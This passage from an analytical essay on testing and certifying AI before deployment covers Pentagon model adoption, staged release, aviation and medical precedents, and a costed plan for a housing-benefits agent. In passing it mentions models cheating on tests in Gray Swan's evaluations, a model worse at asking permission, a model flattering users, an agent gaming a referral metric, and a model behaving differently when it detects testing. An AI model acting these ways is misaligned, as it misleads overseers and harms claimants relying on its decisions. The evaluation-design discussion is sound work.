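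For some uses, even that claim is too weak. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one wrong target on the first day, unless a person caught it.

Adding testers also can't speed up the discovery of faults that take months to develop. An agent may go wrong only after it has built up a long memory, and operators may check its work carefully in the first week but hardly at all by the tenth. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing mainly how fast the company's models were improving. The government could gain some time by testing before release, since its voluntary framework offers access up to 30 days early. A department with this access could have 60 days in total for testing and still meet the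 rule.

### The case for moving quickly

Keeping an old model in service is also risky. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5's cheating rate was ten percentage points higher than its successor's. An agency that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day and waited 60 days to upgrade would see about 6,000 more cases of cheating than if it had upgraded immediately. Attackers have also had longer to study an old model's weaknesses.

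Real-world use reveals faults that laboratories miss, as happened within days with GPT-4o. Rivals also will not wait for Americans to finish testing. Hegseth describes military AI as a race, and the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* says the department must match the private AI sector's speed to keep its battlefield advantage.

These are good reasons to start testing a new model early, but not to skip the tests. Newer models are often better on average, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at asking permission, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than its predecessor in most of the languages that Monjur and colleagues tested. An agency can't tell whether an upgrade is an improvement without testing it.

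Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago, and they think the old approach of "test now, deploy forever" no longer works for models that change constantly. But they argue that military advantage depends more on how widely a force can use a technology than on who fields the newest version first. Operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it, so a rushed evaluation can slow adoption. They may also trust it too much, because it gives fluent recommendations with precise coordinates.

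According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not reported on their progress. Permission to skip requirements was apparently not enough to keep the projects on schedule. Their evidence on the models themselves is weaker, because the hallucination rates they cite, roughly 27% to 85%, come from a benchmark published in April 2025 and are out of date.

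*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, which lowers the standard AI has to meet and lets the military adopt it sooner. The result could be a race to the bottom that harms national security. A rival that rushes an unreliable model into service also has to deal with its faults.

### Staged release or haste

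In a staged release, an organisation gives a new model to a few users or a small share of tasks, checks the results, and expands its use only if they are good enough. Suppose the airline handles 100,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new model for three days. If the model mishandles one conversation in 200, about 15 passengers will be affected, compared with 1,500 if the airline had switched everyone at once. If staff check all 3,000 conversations and find no fault, they can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 for conversations like those.

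A staged release produces evidence only if somebody looks for failures. OpenAI's small user trial was a kind of staged release, but it measured users' approval. The Pentagon could make a similar mistake. Its strategy calls for field experiments with feedback "within days not years", but the measures it specifies are deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and heavy use of a tool does not show that its answers are right.

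EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in GAO's survey of ten military uses of AI, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. GAO does not treat the ten cases as representative. An unmonitored system could stay in service for a year without producing any evidence about its reliability. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) advised federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

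Some of the missing testers could come from the units that use the systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief says testing can no longer be "one and done" and suggests qualifying people to test AI within their own units. The January strategy also requires systems built from parts the department can replace quickly. This design would let a unit go back to an old model when a new one fails, if the supplier still offers the old one.

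How much an organisation can safely learn from using a model depends on whether people notice its errors and can undo them. Many ChatGPT users could see that the model was flattering them, and OpenAI restored the old version in about a day. An officer may be unable to tell that a set of coordinates is wrong, and nobody can undo a strike. The Pentagon could reasonably give a new model to office staff within 30 days for drafting and summarising, while keeping it out of targeting until there is much stronger evidence. The January memorandum does not distinguish between these uses and calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons".

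## A development process that would meet the requirements

Regulators in aviation, medicine and road transport have already decided what evidence they require before people depend on a learned component. So far they have approved such components only for narrow tasks. Most of the steps they require would also work for an agent built on a general-purpose model, if the agent were first limited to one job.

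### Learned components in aircraft, hospitals and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the company chose this function because it was harmless. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the network replaces an ordinary algorithm that needs more computing power. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted that such evidence could satisfy its existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

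PilotEye is a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can spot a small Cessna two miles away. Its makers applied for certification in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. In late 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the system had passed two of four audits and that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI in civil aviation. The system's neural networks do not learn in flight, and engineers test each update before installing it on the ground.

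Under EASA's approach, called "learning assurance", the developer must state how well the network generalises, show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and be able to trace each version of the model back to the raw data. Structural coverage, a familiar measure from software testing, doesn't help here. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

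EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in functions at the two highest levels of criticality. Its November 2025 proposal for AI rules left generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to public comments on that proposal, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. A company that wanted to put a language model in a cockpit would have no settled route to approval.

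Medical regulators have more experience. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The FDA handles frequent updates through the predetermined change control plan, on which it published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits the plan with the original device. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the plan contains the changes the manufacturer may make, a test protocol with pass marks, and an assessment of benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

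The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose one lung disease, updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The manufacturer tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in specific subgroups.

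Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices from 2024. It also found data on race or ethnicity in only 26 of the public summaries. A plan also covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. In Europe, an update may trigger a new assessment, and manufacturers often leave their models unchanged to avoid the cost, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

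Developers of driverless cars write safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, lists what the argument should cover but doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. In California, companies also need state permits, which limit where and how their cars may operate. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

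Pan and colleagues use the Californian test data to show how modest the claims in such a case should be. Disengagements per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall, but the change could have been due to chance, so Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

Anyone using a general-purpose model could copy several of these practices by freezing the network, agreeing on tests in advance, keeping test data separate and not relaxing requirements for AI components. Describing the inputs is much harder, because members of the public can type anything into a general-purpose model, whereas an altitude adviser receives only a few kinds of flight data.

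### Setting limits for a benefits agent

Suppose a government office receives 200,000 housing-benefit claims a year and wants an agent, built on a commercial foundation model, to decide them. The agent reads the application and supporting documents, then approves the claim, refuses it or passes it to a caseworker. Caseworkers now spend 30 minutes on each claim and refuse 30% of them.

The office first defines the agent's operating envelope, which covers new claims from tenants, in five languages, under the current rules. Appeals, suspected fraud and claims from homeless people go straight to a caseworker. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what a system should not be used for. Foundation model developers publish lists of forbidden uses, but these mostly cover abuse, and the office could not learn from them which claims the model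 handles badly.

Next the office decides what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, which help to find those that a plain accuracy test would miss:

| Level | Possible failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The agent reads a monthly wage as a weekly one | Software checks the figure against the payslip |
| Operating loop | It refuses a claim because a document is missing, without asking for it | Software blocks refusals on incomplete files |
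| Agent's conduct | It opens the records of the claimant's neighbour | Its account can open only the current claim |
| Network and governance | A second copy of the model checks refusals and repeats the error | A caseworker does the checking |

They advise engineers to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's but to restrict its access as if it were untrusted. The office also needs to cap referrals to a person, say at 15% of claims. Justified referrals count as successes, so without a cap an agent could pass every test by referring every claim.

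Developers can check some requirements without knowing the correct answer for each case. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that developers should write requirements before they collect data, and give two examples of models built without them. In the first, researchers wrote 243 logical rules for labelling road scenes, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At least 89% of the predictions of six driving models broke one or more of these rules. In the second, neural networks predicted patients' risk of developing diabetes within one to ten years. For more than 99% of patients, the predicted risk fell at some point as the period got longer, although the risk over a longer period cannot be lower. The benefits office could similarly check that raising a claimant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns a refusal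 into an approval. It could test thousands of such pairs of claims without asking an expert.

The office then sets a limit for each severity of error. It might tolerate an unclear letter in 1 claim in 20 and a wrong payment in 1 in 100. For the serious error, refusing somebody who is entitled to the benefit, it sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 claims. That limit still allows up to 200 wrongly refused people a year, so elected officials should approve it, ideally after somebody has measured how often caseworkers make the same mistake. More often, a developer runs the benchmarks first and the buyer then decides whether the score looks good enough.

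### Records and tests

The developer keeps the full training record and lets an auditor see the parts it will not publish. The office keeps its own record of instructions, rule texts, software and any examples it uses for fine-tuning. Today a customer usually gets only a model card and a version name.

To test the agent, caseworkers decide a set of real past claims independently of it, and the office compares their answers with the agent's. The office runs the agent on every claim five times to separate erratic failures from consistent ones, but counts only one run per claim towards the sample size.

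By the usual formula, 2,995 cases without a serious error would support the 1-in-1,000 limit overall. Testing ten groups of claimants separately, divided by language, age and disability, would take 2,995 such cases for each group, or 29,950 in total. The office doesn't need a stricter confidence level even though it is testing ten groups, because the agent passes only if all ten groups pass, and a group whose true rate is over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

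Even a good agent, with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 5% chance of passing, because it must complete all 29,950 cases without an error. If the office decides beforehand to allow up to three errors per group, it needs 7,752 cases in each group, or 77,520 in total, and this agent's chance of passing rises to 92%.

A human check makes this much easier. If the agent can approve claims alone but a caseworker must confirm every refusal, and caseworkers catch 80% of the wrong refusals, the agent can wrongly refuse up to 1 claim in 200 and the office as a whole will still meet its limit. With one error allowed per group, testing 947 cases in each group is enough, and the good agent has a 96% chance of passing.

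For the table, we assume that an expert decision takes 30 minutes and costs $25, that 20 caseworkers each spend 1,600 hours a year on the work, and that one run of the agent costs $1.

| | Agent decides alone | Caseworker confirms refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent's wrong refusals | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Cases overall, if no errors occur | 2,995 | 598 |
| Cases in ten groups, if no errors occur | 29,950 | 5,980 |
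| Cases in ten groups, with some errors allowed | 77,520 | 9,470 |
| Time to decide those cases | Over 14 months | 8 weeks |
| Cost of the tests | $2.3 million | $0.3 million |

Without the human check, the office might also run out of cases. If the smallest group makes up 2% of claimants, it submits 4,000 claims a year, and 7,752 cases would be nearly two years' worth.

The whole saving depends on caseworkers catching 80% of wrong refusals, so the office must measure how many they catch. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Caseworkers who see very few wrong refusals may stop looking for them, and they may misjudge the same claims as the agent. The office could take 100 wrong refusals that this agent or earlier versions really made and slip them into the caseworkers' work. If the caseworkers catch at least 87, the office can be 95% confident that they catch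 more than 80% of errors like these. It should repeat the exercise regularly, because attention fades.

### The safety case and the outside check

The office now writes down why it believes the agent is safe enough. Pan and colleagues provide headings for what they call a reliability case, which would look like this when filled in:

| Heading | Entry for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide new housing-benefit claims or refer them |
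| Operating envelope | Tenants, five languages, current rules; no appeals, fraud or homelessness cases |
| Failure definition | Refusing an entitled person (serious); paying the wrong amount (moderate) |
| Metrics | Wrong refusals per claim, overall and by group; share that caseworkers catch |
| Evidence | 9,470 cases with five runs each; 100 planted errors |
| Monitoring | Refusals that caseworkers overturn; random reviews of approvals |
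| Limits and renewal | Valid for this model, these rules and these tools only |

A good safety case also lists the reasons it might be wrong. Here, the past claims may not resemble next year's claims, the caseworkers who wrote the answer key may share a misunderstanding of the rules, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

An assessor from outside both companies should then try to find flaws in the argument. The assessor would choose some of the test claims, keep them secret until the test, interview caseworkers and publish a conclusion that neither the developer nor the office can edit. Frontier developers still largely choose who examines their evidence. The EU AI Act will not change this for the benefits office. It classes decisions on public benefits as high-risk, but it lets providers assess their own compliance for this use and most of the others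 it lists.

### Release, monitoring and changes

The office starts in "shadow mode", in which the agent and caseworkers decide the same live claims but only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. Experts review the disagreements and a sample of the claims that both refused. This delays no claims and produces test cases with little extra work. Next the agent makes recommendations, then approves simple claims by itself, then all claims within the envelope. Pan and colleagues would similarly limit early use to tasks that a person confirms, and allow irreversible actions only after the controls have worked in the field.

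The office uses one frozen version of the model throughout. Its contract requires the developer to keep that version available for a year and to announce changes to the hardware and serving software, since EASA requires an impact analysis for those too. Many AI services now update a model without changing its name and retire old versions on the developer's schedule. An office that chose an open-weight model could keep its version indefinitely, but the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated much more often than the best closed ones.

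The human check also provides much of the monitoring. The office refuses about 1,150 claims a week. At the agent's limit of 1 wrong refusal in 200 claims, caseworkers will overturn about 15 refusals a week. If an unnoticed change raises the rate to 1 in 50, they will overturn about 60, and somebody should notice within days. Counting appeals would be slower and less reliable, because many wrongly refused people never appeal. Many organisations count users and time saved rather than errors. Pan and colleagues recommend that the response grow with the risk, from extra logging to pausing the agent or cutting off its access.

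Changes need their own rules. Pan and colleagues would record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. The office can agree on the tests beforehand, as the FDA's plans do:

| Change | Test agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| New benefit rates | Automatic checks of the payment calculation |
| New instructions or document reader | All 9,470 stored cases |
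| New model | Stored cases, 1,894 fresh ones, planted errors, then shadow mode |
| New kind of claim | A new failure analysis and safety case |

Retesting costs far less than the first test because the office already has the answers. Five runs of 9,470 cases cost about $47,000. Replacing a fifth of the cases each time, to keep the set from going stale, costs about another $47,000 and takes 20 caseworkers a week and a half. Retesting for four new models a year would therefore cost roughly $380,000.

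The office has to send its test cases to the developer's servers to run them, so its contract should forbid the developer from training on them. Old tests can also miss new faults. Fibresolve's new version did the same job as the old one, but a new foundation model may have learned to cheat in ways nobody thought of when writing the test.

### Who should do what

Each party should be responsible for what it knows and controls. Only the developer can explain how it trained the model, and only the office knows its claimants and rules.

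| Step | Developer | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope and limits | Publish known weaknesses | Define the task, failures and tolerated rates |
| Records | Keep data, training and grader records | Keep instructions, rules and event logs |
| Tests | Test for general faults such as cheating | Test on its own claims, by group |
| Safety case | Supply evidence to the assessor | Write the case and answer for it |
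| Release and versions | Keep old versions; announce changes | Release in stages; approve each change |
| Monitoring | Warn all customers of faults found anywhere | Watch decisions; report faults to the developer |

A small office may hire a contractor to build the agent, but it should not let the contractor set the tolerated error rate. The developer should not have to prove that its model is safe for every possible use, because no developer can.

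### Three views of whether the process is worthwhile

Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist at De Montfort University, argued in the British Computer Society article *Does current AI represent a dead end?* (2024) that nobody can responsibly engineer large neural networks for critical uses. Engineers normally manage complexity by building a system from parts they can understand and check separately. A large network has no such parts inside it, so engineers can only test the whole, and they can't repair one fault without risking others.

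The benefits example supports much of Boiten's argument. If the agent misjudges a claim, the office can add a check or change the instructions, but it cannot correct the reasoning inside the model. It also cannot confirm that the agent's stated reason for a refusal is the real one, so a caseworker has to establish the reason from the rules. However, the office needs the agent to make no more than 1 error in 200, and it can establish that by testing the whole system. If the limit were one in a million, the office could never test enough cases, and Boiten would be right. His argument is a strong reason to keep the caseworker in charge of refusals, but a weaker reason to stop the agent from approving claims.

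Reliability engineers think existing methods are enough. Pan and colleagues argue that an engineer can begin without any new statistical method. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford, discussing Collins's altitude network, says "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance" and argues for judging a function by its behaviour, whether or not it uses a neural network. The benefits plan uses only standard methods, namely sampling, failure analysis, planted errors and change control.

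The standard methods work here because the office restricted a general-purpose model to one task with a clear answer. They would not produce a failure rate for the model as a whole. Pan and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet measured how much the controls they recommend for agents improve reliability in the field, because no public repository links agents' failures to how much people used the agents.

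Others object that the delay from such processes does more harm than the processes prevent, as Secretary Hegseth argues about military AI. With caseworkers confirming refusals, the agent would save the benefits office about $3.3 million a year, so eight weeks of testing would forgo about $0.5 million in savings. The tests would cost another $0.3 million. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant $6,000 in a year, the $0.8 million total equals the losses of about 130 claimants. An untested agent that wrongly refused 2% of claims would harm about 130 people in about nine weeks, even if caseworkers caught four in five of its mistakes.

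Delay can also hurt claimants. If caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 1 claim in 100, and the new arrangement would reduce that to 1 in 1,000, an eight-week delay leaves about 280 more people without their benefit. This is the best argument for deploying sooner, but the office has not yet confirmed the improvement. Shadow mode lets it do so while ordinary work continues.

The objection is stronger against testing the agent to work alone. Dropping the human check would save a further $1.5 million a year, but the tests would cost $2 million more and take over a year longer, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. It is therefore sensible to keep the check. In this example, the reliability engineers have the stronger argument, as long as the task stays narrow and a person confirms refusals.

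### What would make firms comply

Courts can hold a company liable for its AI's errors. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. The award was only about C$800, too little to justify a testing department. Liability gives companies a stronger reason to test when many victims can sue together or when one error is very expensive. A person wrongly refused a benefit may never learn of the error, and is unlikely to be able to pay a lawyer.

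Insurers could charge careful firms less, as they do for firms with good fire safety, but they would need to know failure rates, which cannot be calculated from today's incident registries. Such discounts will probably come after record-keeping improves, rather than cause the improvement.

Licensing has been effective in aviation and medicine because the regulator can keep a product off the market. It depends on a stated use, so it would suit benefits agents better than foundation models. Licensing can also be slow and expensive. PilotEye's makers had waited almost four years when AOPA described their progress, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if American and European regulators each demand a separate process, the expense may rule out machine learning in aircraft.

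Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The benefits office cannot confirm that a developer's training records exist or that it reports faults to customers, but evaluators inside the company could. The waiting period, however, applies to the developer's own research and would not give customers time to test. Outside testers looking for catastrophic risks would also be unlikely to check whether a model misreads payslips more often in one language than in another.

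The office can still set requirements through the contract, without waiting for a new law. It can refuse to buy unless the developer freezes versions, announces changes and opens its records to an assessor, and it can hold back part of the price until the agent passes its tests. Such terms have some force. Pan and colleagues cite the case of Deloitte, which agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors. But one housing office has little bargaining power over a frontier developer, which may prefer to lose the sale. If all of a country's benefit offices demanded the same terms, refusing would cost the developer far more, and the offices could share the test cases.
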